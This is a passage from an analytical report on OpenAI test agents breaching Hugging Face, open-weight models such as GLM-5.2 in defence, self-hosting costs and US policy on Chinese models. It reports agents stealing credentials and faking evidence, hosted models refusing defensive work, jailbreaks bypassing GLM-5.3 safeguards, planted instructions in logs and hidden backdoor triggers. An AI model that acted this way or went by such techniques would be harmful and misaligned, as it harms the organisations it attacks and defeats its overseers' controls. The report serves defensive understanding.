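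If Saxe is right, guardrails and monitoring did hold attackers back, and the release of GLM-5.2 made these safeguards less effective. This is a problem for Delangue and Wolf's argument, since attackers now have capable models without guardrails partly because companies release open-weight models. Attackers' access to such models therefore cannot by itself justify the next release.

The models attackers can download are still weaker than the best ones. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through, while the leading American models got much further. GLM-5.3 has narrowed this gap. Blanco reports that it built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview.

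#### Can defenders adopt the models as quickly?

Papadatos considers Delangue's claim overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital needs longer because it has to avoid disrupting the computers its patients depend on and may have few security staff. A hospital that runs a model itself also takes on new duties. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and security testing, most of which a criminal gang can skip.

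Hugging Face is an unusual defender because it is an AI company whose staff know how to run large models. It was able to switch to GLM-5.2 during an emergency, but a hospital that faced the same refusals might have had no alternative ready.

Defenders have one large advantage because fixing a flaw in a widely used program protects everyone who installs the fix. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Axios reports that Z.ai claims its GLM models have found more than 2,400, including over 1,000 in the two most serious categories. Both companies were promoting their own models, and finding a vulnerability protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it.

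Saxe is more optimistic than Papadatos about this race, and writes that defenders have so far fixed flaws found with AI much faster than attackers have exploited new ones. Saxe wants defenders to adopt AI as widely as possible, including restricted hosted models such as Mythos. Hosted models would help defenders without giving attackers any new weights.

How quickly defenders benefit probably depends on the task. Using a model for forensic analysis is relatively easy, since an investigator can run it on copies of old logs without changing any live system. Preventing attacks takes longer, because it means repairing and updating many programs and machines.

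#### Can one case support a general claim?

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) presents the breach as evidence that open models help defenders and so make people safer. The breach does show that an open model can help defenders, since GLM-5.2 did work that hosted models had refused. But whether open models increase safety overall also depends on the attacks they make possible. The breach provides no evidence about that, because closed models carried out the attack.

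Ng also argues that people should worry less about making models safe and more about using them responsibly, as with a hammer. But responsible use is hard to enforce with an open-weight model, because the developer can't see or stop misuse.

The breach gives even less support to Delangue's claim about millions of attacks, because GLM-5.2 analysed the attack only after Hugging Face's staff had stopped it. Better evidence would include how often guardrails block real investigations, how often approved access to a hosted model would have avoided the problem, and how many attackers rely on open-weight models, which is the hardest of the three to count.

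### What did Z.ai achieve by delaying GLM-5.3's weights?

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. traeai quotes the company as warning of "clear dual-use risks" and promising "a staged approach to release". Selected security partners would first test the model in controlled settings while Z.ai strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws with a GLM model. It acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 after releasing the weights.

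While the weights were delayed, the public could still use the model through Z.ai's API and subscriptions starting at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai could at least monitor these customers and block them. By then it had also released the weights of a smaller model in the same family, GLM-5.3 Flash.

Delaying the release of a model's weights can protect people if it gives them time to repair flaws that the model would find. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a program with a serious flaw, a fix is ready on the first day of the delay, and every two weeks half of the organisations that are still exposed install it. When the weights come out two weeks later, 500 organisations are still exposed. With a six-week delay, the number would be 125. But if the fix takes two weeks to write, all 1,000 are still exposed when the weights come out after two weeks.

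A delay also lets the developer change its mind. If the partners had found GLM-5.3 much more dangerous than expected, Z.ai could have kept the weights private, an option it lost once it released them.

Two weeks is short compared with the time defenders already had. Open-weight models trail in hacking by four to seven months, which AISI treats as time for defenders to prepare. Two more weeks lengthen that time by roughly a tenth. Anthropic gave trusted defenders more time when it restricted Mythos Preview in April, four to five months before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. Z.ai's restriction was temporary, while OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their most capable models for hacking.

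The delay does not seem to have produced strong safeguards either. In tests published on 29 September, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison. Even perfect refusals would have protected only against people who used the model as Z.ai released it, since others could remove them. When a model is open-weight, time is probably better spent fixing software flaws than improving refusals.

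Keeping GLM-5.3 private would not have fully contained these abilities either, because GLM-5.3 is GLM-5.2 with further training, and GLM-5.2's weights were already public. Another organisation could start from the same model, though it would need a lot of computing power and expertise to get similar results.

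## What does it take for a defender to run such a model itself?

To run GLM-5.2, a defender needs a server with eight powerful AI chips and someone who knows how to operate it. Renting the server costs less than $2,000 for a few days, but almost $200,000 for a year of continuous use. Self-hosting keeps attack records and stolen credentials away from AI companies, but the model can still make mistakes or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in the logs. Many small organisations would do better to line up an incident response firm or get approved access to a hosted model before an attack.

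Hugging Face's disclosure advised defenders to keep a tested model ready on their own computers. Four days later, on 20 July, Boudier and Hernández Calabrés (2026) published *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a practical guide to self-hosting, on Hugging Face's blog. They called the refusals a lesson that every enterprise security team "should act on right now".

GLM-5.2 was a sensible choice in July, when it was probably the strongest open-weight model and rarely refused security work. It also had the permissive MIT licence. Its successor, GLM-5.3, has a different licence, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026), so a company should read that licence before building an emergency plan around GLM-5.3.

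### How much memory does GLM-5.2 need?

Large AI models usually run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once and have their own fast memory. To run at full speed, GLM-5.2 needs all its parameters in that memory, even though it uses only a small fraction of them at a time. The space they take up in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. At 8 bits each, GLM-5.2's 753 billion parameters take up 753 GB.

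A standard server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 GB of memory (8 × 141 GB). The table compares this with the simple calculation and with the minimums in the GLM-5.2 recipe from vLLM, a free program for running AI models.

| Storage per parameter | Calculated size | vLLM's minimum | Enough memory on eight H200s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1,506 GB | 1,786 GB | No |
| 8 bits | 753 GB | 893 GB | Yes |
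| 4 bits | 377 GB | 558 GB | Yes, but Nvidia's version needs newer chips |

vLLM's minimums are about 20% larger than the files themselves, which leaves some room to work. The 4-bit minimum looks too high because Nvidia's 4-bit version is only partly 4-bit. Nvidia compressed the experts and left the rest of the model at 8 or 16 bits, so the file is about 465 GB instead of 377 GB.

Hugging Face probably ran this version, since it fits both published descriptions of the company's copy, as adapted by Nvidia and as compressed.

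The model also needs memory for its input, because it stores intermediate results for every token it has read to avoid recalculating them for each new one. An eight-H200 server has 375 GB left for this and everything else after loading the 8-bit weights. For inputs of a full million tokens, vLLM recommends using eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which have 180 GB each, and storing the intermediate results at 8 bits, which roughly halves their size.

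All the analysis agents on a server share its working memory, so a team can give a few agents very long stretches of the log or many agents short ones, but probably not both at once.

### What does it cost?

Hugging Face sells private access to the 4-bit version for $22 an hour, according to an undated catalogue entry, *GLM-5.2-NVFP4*. The price covers a server with eight Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 chips and 768 GB of memory. That is enough for the 4-bit version but not for the 8-bit one that the US government tested.

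| Use | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One investigation of two and a half days | 60 | $1,320 |
| One month without a break | 730 | $16,060 |
| One year without a break | 8,760 | $192,720 |

These figures leave out the staff who set up the server and check the results, and their time would probably cost more than the server during a short investigation.

Buying the hardware makes little sense for a company that needs it only after a breach. aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), from the Belgian research institute imec, found that owning a server costs about as much as renting one if you count only the hours it is in use. But the owner also pays for the idle hours. aistack cites published figures of 15–22% average use for systems that serve a company's own programmers. A defender who needed the server for 60 hours a year would use it less than 1% of the time.

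A company that plans to rent a server may find none available on the day it needs one. It can reduce this risk by preparing set-ups with two suppliers.

### How hard is the set-up?

The basic set-up takes only a few commands. Lambda, a company that rents out AI servers, tells users to start a server with eight B200 chips, connect to it, run one command that fetches the software and the weights, and send a short test query to confirm that the model is available. Nvidia's page on GLM-5.2 lists Linux as the supported operating system and several free programs that can run the model, including vLLM and SGLang.

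Downloading the weights takes longer. The 8-bit version needs at least 100 minutes at one gigabit per second, and about 17 hours at 100 megabits per second. A company that has just cut its network off from the internet to contain an attack may not be able to download anything. Defenders should therefore download the weights in advance and store them where an intruder in the main network can't reach them.

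The server uses the same kind of interface as OpenAI's models, so many existing tools can connect to it. Lambda also provides settings for running Claude Code with GLM-5.2 instead of Claude. This may help explain how Hugging Face could switch models during an emergency, since its staff were reportedly using a security tool built on Claude Code.

Copying such instructions unchanged could create new weaknesses. One of Lambda's commands makes the server accept connections from any network address, and the sample settings use "dummy" as the access key. These settings are fine for a quick trial behind a firewall, but a server holding stolen passwords needs real access controls.

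Lambda's commands also include an option that lets the software run code supplied with a model. vLLM's recipe for GLM-5.2 omits it, so a defender using vLLM can probably leave it out. The agents broke into Hugging Face partly through a similar feature, which ran code supplied with a dataset.

### Is one server fast enough?

A single server could probably have read Hugging Face's whole log in a few hours. If the 17,600 recorded actions averaged 500 tokens each, the log would contain 8.8 million tokens. In Lambda's test, a server with eight B200 chips handled 32 requests at once and read between 5,000 and 5,800 tokens per second, while writing about a quarter as many. At that speed, one pass through the log would take less than half an hour.

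Agents in real use are slower. aistack measured about 170 tokens per second on the same kind of server with 16 coding sessions running at once. If that figure counts the tokens the model writes, writing the 2.2 million tokens of notes from one pass would take more than three and a half hours. Either speed is consistent with Hugging Face's estimate that the analysis took hours, although a thorough investigation would need several passes.

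GLM-5.2 took a median of 26 minutes per task in aistack's coding test, roughly five times as long as Claude Code. It solved 62.5% of the 64 tasks, the same share as Claude Opus 4.8. Speed matters less for log analysis than it does when a programmer is waiting for the result, because agents can work overnight.

A more capable open-weight model may need a larger server. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 TB. Once aistack allowed for working memory, the model didn't fit on the eight B200 chips, so aistack had to use a server that costs about 20% more.

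### Where does the data go?

A defender can use a Chinese model without sending data to China. Telkom University's *AI Safety Regulations in the U.S. Could Give Hackers an Edge* (2026) points out that Hugging Face did not go through Z.ai. If it had used Z.ai's hosted service, it would have sent working credentials and details of its internal network to a Chinese company. *GLM-5.2 Review* warns that China's National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, covers the servers behind that service.

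There are also ways of using the model that involve neither Z.ai nor a company's own hardware.

| Way of using GLM-5.2 | Who handles the attack records |
|---|---|
| Z.ai's hosted service | Z.ai |
| Another company's hosted service | That company |
| A rented private server | The defender, on a cloud company's hardware |
| The defender's own computers | Only the defender |

On 29 October, ModelIndex.ai's *GLM 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 36 providers of GLM-5.2. The American company Cloudflare charged $0.19 per million tokens of input and $8 per million tokens of output. One pass through the log in the example above would cost about $19, less than the private server costs per hour. But the defender would have to trust Cloudflare with the records, and any hosting company can add filters that block attack code.

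A rented private server is safer than a shared service, but the hardware still belongs to someone else. Hugging Face protects its private servers with the customer's Hugging Face login token. After a breach, an intruder who has stolen that token may be able to use the server too, so the investigators should create a new token on a clean computer.

The records may leave the company's computers even if the model runs there, because the software around the model may send data elsewhere. Lambda's settings for Claude Code, for example, turn off its usage reporting. Blocking all outgoing connections with a firewall is more reliable than changing a setting in each program.

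Self-hosting also leaves the defender with jobs that a provider would otherwise do. theCUBE Research lists installing security fixes, isolating the system and checking where the model came from. It points out that the agents got into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, so control over the company's own models would not have kept them out.

#### Did Hugging Face offer free computing for GLM-5.2?

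Hugging Face made GLM-5.2 free to use for six hours in June, well before the breach. On 20 July, 华 reported that the company had paid for up to six hours of computing for users around the world. AK (2026) dated the offer to 18 June in a post on X and said people could use the model with any coding agent through Hugging Face's Inference Providers service.

The offer was not meant for attack victims and did not involve self-hosting. Hugging Face's service passed the requests to five companies, including Z.ai, so a defender who used it for an investigation could have ended up sending attack records to China.

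### Can a defender trust the model's conclusions?

Running a model privately does not make its answers more accurate or remove the danger of planted instructions, though GLM-5.2 resisted such instructions fairly well in the US government's office-based tests.

An attacker can also mislead investigators without giving the model any instructions. According to SANS, the agents that attacked Hugging Face left partly invented evidence. Suppose an agent writes in its notes that it copied a customer database, but the connection had failed. A model that reads only the notes would report a theft that never happened, so the model also needs records that the attacker could not have written, such as network traffic logs.

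Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure because its staff could not tell whether some code was left over from the ExploitGym test or was a real rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence. Rebuilding a machine takes more work than reading a report about it but doesn't depend on the report being right.

A company can measure a model's accuracy before it needs the model. It could hide 50 fake passwords in a copy of its old logs, scramble some of them as the agents did, and count how many the model finds. If the model finds 45, its true success rate on similar material is probably between 78% and 97%. The company could also plant a few false instructions and see whether the model follows them. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, its compression or the software around it.

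#### Could the weights contain a backdoor?

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. For example, a model might analyse logs correctly but leave out every entry that mentions a certain web address. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) accepts that Chinese models could come with backdoors. There seems to be no public evidence of one in GLM-5.2.

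Nobody can rule out a backdoor by looking at the weights, which are hundreds of billions of unlabeled numbers. Tests can easily miss one too. If one input in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing it. If the trigger is a random string of twelve characters, random tests will practically never find it.

This is true of models from any country. Customers of a hosted American model know even less in one respect, because they can't examine its weights or check whether the provider has changed them. A self-hosted model stays the same, so a defender can test one copy and keep using it.

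Running a model on a computer with no outside connection limits what a backdoor could do. A model only produces text, which has no effect on other systems until a person or program acts on it. An isolated model with a backdoor could still give a false report, but it couldn't send passwords to its developer. It would be much more dangerous in an agent with internet access and permission to run commands.

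A defender who worries about false reports can have a second model from another supplier read the same records. One candidate is Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, though Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) estimates that it needs eight GPUs and more than 1 TB of memory. Two models from different companies are unlikely to have the same backdoor, but they may well make some of the same mistakes.

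### What can a small organisation do?

Soon after the disclosure, a reader asked on Hugging Face's site whether a company without an expensive server could do this kind of analysis, and whether Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller open-weight model, would be "enough".

There doesn't seem to be a public test that answers this. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 27 GB at 8 bits per parameter, which fits on a single GPU. The single-GPU model that aistack tested solved about a third of its 64 coding tasks, while Opus 4.8 solved 40 of them. Most log analysis is probably easier than those tasks. A small model could likely pick out suspicious logins and list exposed passwords, but it would be more likely than a large one to miss a connection between distant events or fail to recognise a scrambling method.

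Another reader replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four "Sparks", small desktop computers that Nvidia sells for AI work. Each has 128 GB of memory, so four have 512 GB. Nvidia's 4-bit file would just fit, but the total is below vLLM's minimum of 558 GB. Four Sparks would also be much slower than a proper server. More heavily compressed copies need less memory, and KIberblick gives a minimum of 217 GB for GLM-5.3, which is the same size as GLM-5.2. That is just over 2 bits per parameter, and so much compression could make the model noticeably less accurate.

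Some very small models specialise in security. A Hugging Face blog post describes CyberSecQwen-4B, which runs on an ordinary graphics card with 12 GB of memory. Its developers built it for narrow tasks, such as sorting software flaws into standard categories. It could help a small team decide what to fix first, but it was not designed to reconstruct an attack from thousands of actions.

| Option | Cost | Who handles the records | Main weakness |
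|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller open-weight model | One GPU or less | The organisation | May miss the hardest parts |
| GLM-5.2 on a rented private server | $22 an hour | The organisation, on a cloud company's hardware | Needs a skilled operator |
| Verified access to a hosted model | Normal usage fees | The model's provider | Needs approval in advance and may still block requests |
| Outside response firm | Depends on the contract | The firm and its suppliers | May be busy during a widespread attack |

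ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem* argues that open models should be the foundation of cyber defence, not just a fallback, because the best defensive systems are either unreleased or available only to organisations approved in advance. The argument makes sense for a large company with its own AI engineers. A small organisation would be relying on a server that nobody there can run properly. Approval for hosted models has also become easier to get since July, and SANS notes that the leading hosted models are usually the best available, though a local model sometimes suits an investigation better.

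An organisation without security staff should hire an incident response firm before trying to run a model itself. Someone has to cut off the attacker, rebuild the machines and replace the passwords, and a model that reads logs does none of this. Even Hugging Face, despite its expertise, brought in outside forensic specialists. Before signing a contract, a customer can ask which models the firm uses, where they run and whether the firm has approval to use hosted ones on its clients' data.

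Besides seeking verified access, a company with a few capable engineers can save a tested set-up for a private server at little cost. A four-hour practice run on old logs would cost $88 at Hugging Face's price.

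## How did the episode affect the American debate on Chinese models?

The breach gave opponents of a ban on Chinese models a vivid example, but it probably did little to change policy. Talk of a ban revived in July mainly because of Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model released the day Hugging Face disclosed the breach. In early December, American companies could still download and run Chinese models. Washington had restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, and Congress was considering limits on which models the government itself could use.

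### Did the breach revive the idea of a ban?

The idea of keeping American companies off Chinese models predated the breach by at least a year. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described four ways officials had considered doing this in 2025. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation had blocked all four. In June 2026, a panel of government agencies approved trade restrictions on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

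Kimi K3 then scored near the top of several benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable American models. Axios reported that "last week's rise of Chinese model Kimi" had revived the earlier efforts. It also mentioned new cybersecurity fears and the departure of officials who had opposed restrictions, but not Hugging Face. The breach may have added to those fears, but the public did not yet know that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

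The two stories were easy to connect because they ran at the same time. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), also published on 20 July, noted that the use of a Chinese model was getting more attention than the attack.

A third dispute soon arose over distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Many developers distill their own models, but American AI companies forbid outsiders from distilling theirs on a large scale. On 22 July, the US technology official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of stealing from Claude Fable to build Kimi K3.

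In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They also accused Z.ai of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. If they are right, GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used when Claude refused, may owe some of its ability to American models. But distillation from Fable probably explains only part of Kimi K3's performance. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot launched K3, so its answers could have helped only in the last stages of training.

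### What did the reported options involve?

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply with certain goods, software or technology without a licence. The Hugging Face case suggests that listing a Chinese lab does not end American access to its models, contrary to an Axios report that listing Chinese labs would "effectively cut off" that access. Z.ai, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls by its former name, Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025, but Hugging Face still used GLM-5.2. The list controls what Americans send to a company, and someone who downloads public weights from an American site sends the developer nothing. A listing can still make it harder for a lab to buy American chips, and it may deter cautious customers.

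Officials also considered having the National Security Agency and the White House's cybersecurity office issue a security warning about Chinese labs. Such a warning would have no legal force, but it could still change what companies do, because customers and insurers might ask after a breach why a company had ignored it.

Another option was an executive order requiring companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any breach. Nobody can prove that a model has no backdoor, so the guarantee alone would have deterred many hosts. The liability could also deter them, even if a breach was unlikely. Suppose a cloud company earns $1 million a year from hosting a Chinese model and faces a 1% yearly chance of a breach that would cost it $200 million. Its expected loss from a breach is $2 million a year, so it would do better to drop the model.

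It is unclear whether such an order would have applied to Hugging Face's own use of GLM-5.2. But Hugging Face also distributes Chinese models to the public, and liability for all of them could have threatened its business.

The Commerce Department's draft supply-chain rules might have come closest to a ban. Axios gives few details, but unlike the Entity List, such rules can restrict what American companies buy and use.

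Government procurement rules would affect private companies indirectly. If the rules cover software built on a Chinese model, a company that sells the same program to federal agencies and private customers would have to replace the model or maintain two versions. Many would probably replace it. One of Axios' sources expected this pressure, along with the threat of listings and public criticism of companies that use Chinese models, to be "slower and more durable" than a ban.

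### Could Washington enforce a ban?

A ban on using the models would be very hard to enforce, as Uko argued in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (2026). A compressed copy of GLM-5.2 fits on a portable hard drive and runs without any connection to Z.ai that the government could block. People can also retrain the model, rename it and build it into another product. The House committees that want more control over Chinese models concede that tracing these modified versions is far harder than finding a piece of equipment.

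Export controls have the same weakness. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious one, because a developer needs thousands of them to train its next model.

A ban would still lead cloud companies to stop offering Chinese models, and Hugging Face would probably have to remove them from its site. Criminals would keep their copies, so a ban could deprive many defenders of GLM-5.2 but not attackers, though it might make new models less convenient for both.

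The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cited the breach, arguing that a ban would have prevented Hugging Face from turning to GLM-5.2. This is a good objection to a ban on use, but a weaker objection to the other options, most of which would have let Hugging Face run the model on its own computers.

### Did anyone propose banning all open-weight models?

The administration does not seem to have proposed banning every open-weight model, though many people in late July argued as if it was about to. The restrictions that Axios described were aimed at Chinese models. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the New York Times reported that the White House preferred to ban specific Chinese models rather than all of them.

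An industry letter of 27 July probably added to the confusion. In it, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Kimi K3 had prompted the letter, but the signatories defended open-weight models in general and, as Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes, did not mention China.

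In August, the administration drew up a framework for cooperating with developers before they release powerful models. It did not plan to publish the text, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework does not restrict open models after their release. Access to Chinese models and government purchases of them were still being negotiated separately.

### Why do officials worry about dependence?

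In November, two House committees compared Chinese models to Chinese network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that this equipment was a threat, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees see the same pattern in cheap Chinese drones. They fear AI models will be harder to remove than the network equipment or the drones, because companies often do not know which model is in a product they use.

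They also argue that the models' low prices may not last. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Beijing might also cut off foreign customers. In *China's AI Has Winning Formula*, Hsu cites reports that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to some of their most advanced models.

A cut-off would affect future models but not the copies already on American servers. It could still hurt companies, because open-weight models go out of date quickly. The harm would depend on how easily a company could switch to another model. Hugging Face's move from Claude to GLM-5.2 suggests that switching can be quick when people use a model through standard tools. It would take much longer for a company that had retrained a model on its own data and built products around it, and the committees estimate that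 replacing such a model can take months.

Dependence on a country's models can also give that country influence. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the biggest question is which countries' models everyone else builds on. It reports that seven senators cited the Huawei removal programme when they urged the Commerce Department to examine Chinese models.

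The committees' other concern is security. In late September and early October, attackers broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the committees cite, the attackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These attacks are a better argument for treating Chinese open-weight models as a danger than anything in the Hugging Face case. But a US ban would not have kept the model from someone attacking banks in South Korea.

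### Who would gain from a ban?

American companies use Chinese models mostly because they are cheap and good enough. CEPA's *AI Confusion* puts the price of Kimi K3 at half that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, almost 200 companies, including the startup investor Y Combinator, asked the government not to cut off access, according to a Politico report that Chen and colleagues quoted in Global Times. The companies argued that a ban on downloads would weaken American startups without stopping the models from spreading, and asked for targeted safeguards instead.

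The House committees accept part of this argument. They investigated the use of Chinese models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and concluded that the United States lacked an open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) presents the problem as a choice between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. A ban would remove the cheap models before a replacement was ready.

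OpenAI and Anthropic would probably gain customers if the government restricted open-source models. The breach had prompted David Sacks to complain about American guardrails, and on 19 July he wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios' sources said that these labs or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models.

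The evidence for this charge is weak. The source is anonymous, and OpenAI signed the letter against restrictions. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Under this position, Anthropic could still oppose the release of a particular dangerous model, which could also help its business.

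Opponents of a ban have commercial interests too. The Decoder points out that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models and that many signatories want to reduce the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, compares the dispute to earlier fights over strong encryption in the 1990s and Bitcoin around 2021. In 2000, Microsoft's chief executive said that the free operating system Linux had "the characteristics of communism", and an OpenAI executive has now warned of "full AI communism". People have exaggerated the dangers of open technology before, but those cases are weak evidence that a model that can build working attacks is as harmless as Linux turned out to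 be.

### How did Chinese officials and state media use the case?

Chinese commentators treated the breach as proof that China's open approach to AI is better than America's closed one. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told Global Times that the incident exposed "structural flaws" in American AI development, because filters meant to stop attackers had also blocked defenders. Liu Dian, of Fudan University, argued that China and the United States should work together on monitoring risks and responding to security problems.

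Chen's description of the refusals is fair, but the wider conclusion does not follow from one case. China's record on openness is also mixed. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because they could be misused, and the talks about limiting overseas access suggest Beijing sees open weights as a policy it can change.

Other Chinese experts had already criticized the reported ban in response to Kimi K3, before OpenAI's admission drew much more attention to the Hugging Face breach. In Zhang's *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (2026), the technology analyst Ma Jihua attributed the push to American anxiety about losing a technological monopoly. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, predicted that restrictions would be hard to enforce because American companies also benefit from Chinese models.

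China's Commerce Ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had copied American models through distillation. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, it also argued that distillation is common in both countries. This argument would matter only if some Chinese companies had used distillation, so it weakens the denial a little.

### What if the attacking model had been Chinese?

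On 3 August, Bruce Schneier wrote that it "would be an international crisis" if the agents had run on a Chinese model from a Chinese company.

He is probably right. Officials discussed restrictions after the launch of Kimi K3, even though that model had not attacked anyone. If a Chinese lab's agents had stolen credentials from an American company, many people in Washington would have suspected espionage, and few would have believed it was an accident during a test. OpenAI, by contrast, investigated itself and chose its own outside reviewers.

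Treating American and Chinese labs somewhat differently would be reasonable. American courts can order OpenAI to hand over its records, but they have little power over a company in Beijing. OpenAI also let outsiders read many of its agents' transcripts, which a Chinese lab might have refused. Still, the damage to Hugging Face would have been the same if a Chinese lab's agents had caused it, and a policy based only on where a model comes from would not have prevented this attack.

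Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that the government test all models, whatever their country of origin, for dangers such as hacking ability and loss of human control, and allow only those that pass onto the market. This would be fairer than a ban on Chinese models, but it might not have prevented the July attack either. Most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell, so the tests would have to cover models that companies use only internally.

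Schneier's scenario could also happen with an attacker who is hard to identify. In late July, experts told Axios that open-source models that are easy to jailbreak, especially Chinese ones, would be able to repeat the attack within months (*OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026). Anyone in the world could then attack with a Chinese model, and investigators who identified the model would still not know who had used it.

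### What had Washington done by December?

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the US government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation. No such listing seems to have followed by early December. The main steps since August concern government use, distillation and chips.

| Measure | Status | Direct effect on private use of Chinese models |
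|---|---|---|
| Advisory on distillation | Published in September | None |
| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced in the House on 1 October | None, except for federal suppliers |
| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | Through committee by mid-October | None, except possibly for defence suppliers |
| Rule on remote access to chips | In force since 19 November | None |

In the September advisory, the agencies told American AI companies how to detect distillation, share information about it and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. They did not aim this advice at companies that use Chinese models, and the advisory is not the warning that officials had considered in 2025.

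The China FIREWALL Act would ban federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on such models. Agencies would also have to remove the models from their systems. The bill has exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research, so an agency might still be able to use GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach, depending on how officials interpreted the exceptions.

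Section 1651 would make the Defense Department ban models from Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek and several other named Chinese developers, along with any "derivative models", including retrained, compressed or merged versions. The ban would cover the Nvidia-compressed copy of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face appears to have used. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed its own defence bill by mid-October, but only a committee had approved the Senate's. The two chambers must agree on one text before it can become law.

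The chip rule is the strongest measure so far. Companies now need a licence to use advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to firms based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy these chips could previously rent time on them abroad. The rule does not affect existing models, but it could make their successors slower and more expensive to train. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American labs were cracking down on distillation at the same time.

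Anthropic had announced its part of that crackdown in October. Zhou reports that the company banned tens of thousands of accounts and estimated that it had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning others could extract by 90–99%. Sacks suggested that defences like these could reduce the need for the government to restrict open models.

None of these measures can be clearly traced to the Hugging Face breach. The chip rule continues a long dispute over China's access to American technology, and the advisory is about distillation. The two House committees were already worried about distillation when they began their investigation in April, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). The breach may have helped persuade the White House not to go further. But the administration had already backed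 away from restrictions in 2025 and again in June 2026, so it might well have done the same without it.

### Are there American alternatives?

The breach had a clearer effect on American industry. Soon after OpenAI's admission, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, in which more than 40 companies and other organisations promised to develop and share open tools for protecting software and AI agents. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the group grew out of frustration that Hugging Face could not use American frontier models and had to rely on Chinese ones.

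American companies have since released several open-weight models, though they had commercial reasons to do so even without the breach. The startup Reflection AI, in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first, Beam, in early October. Beam is smaller than GLM-5.2, with 501 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion at a time.

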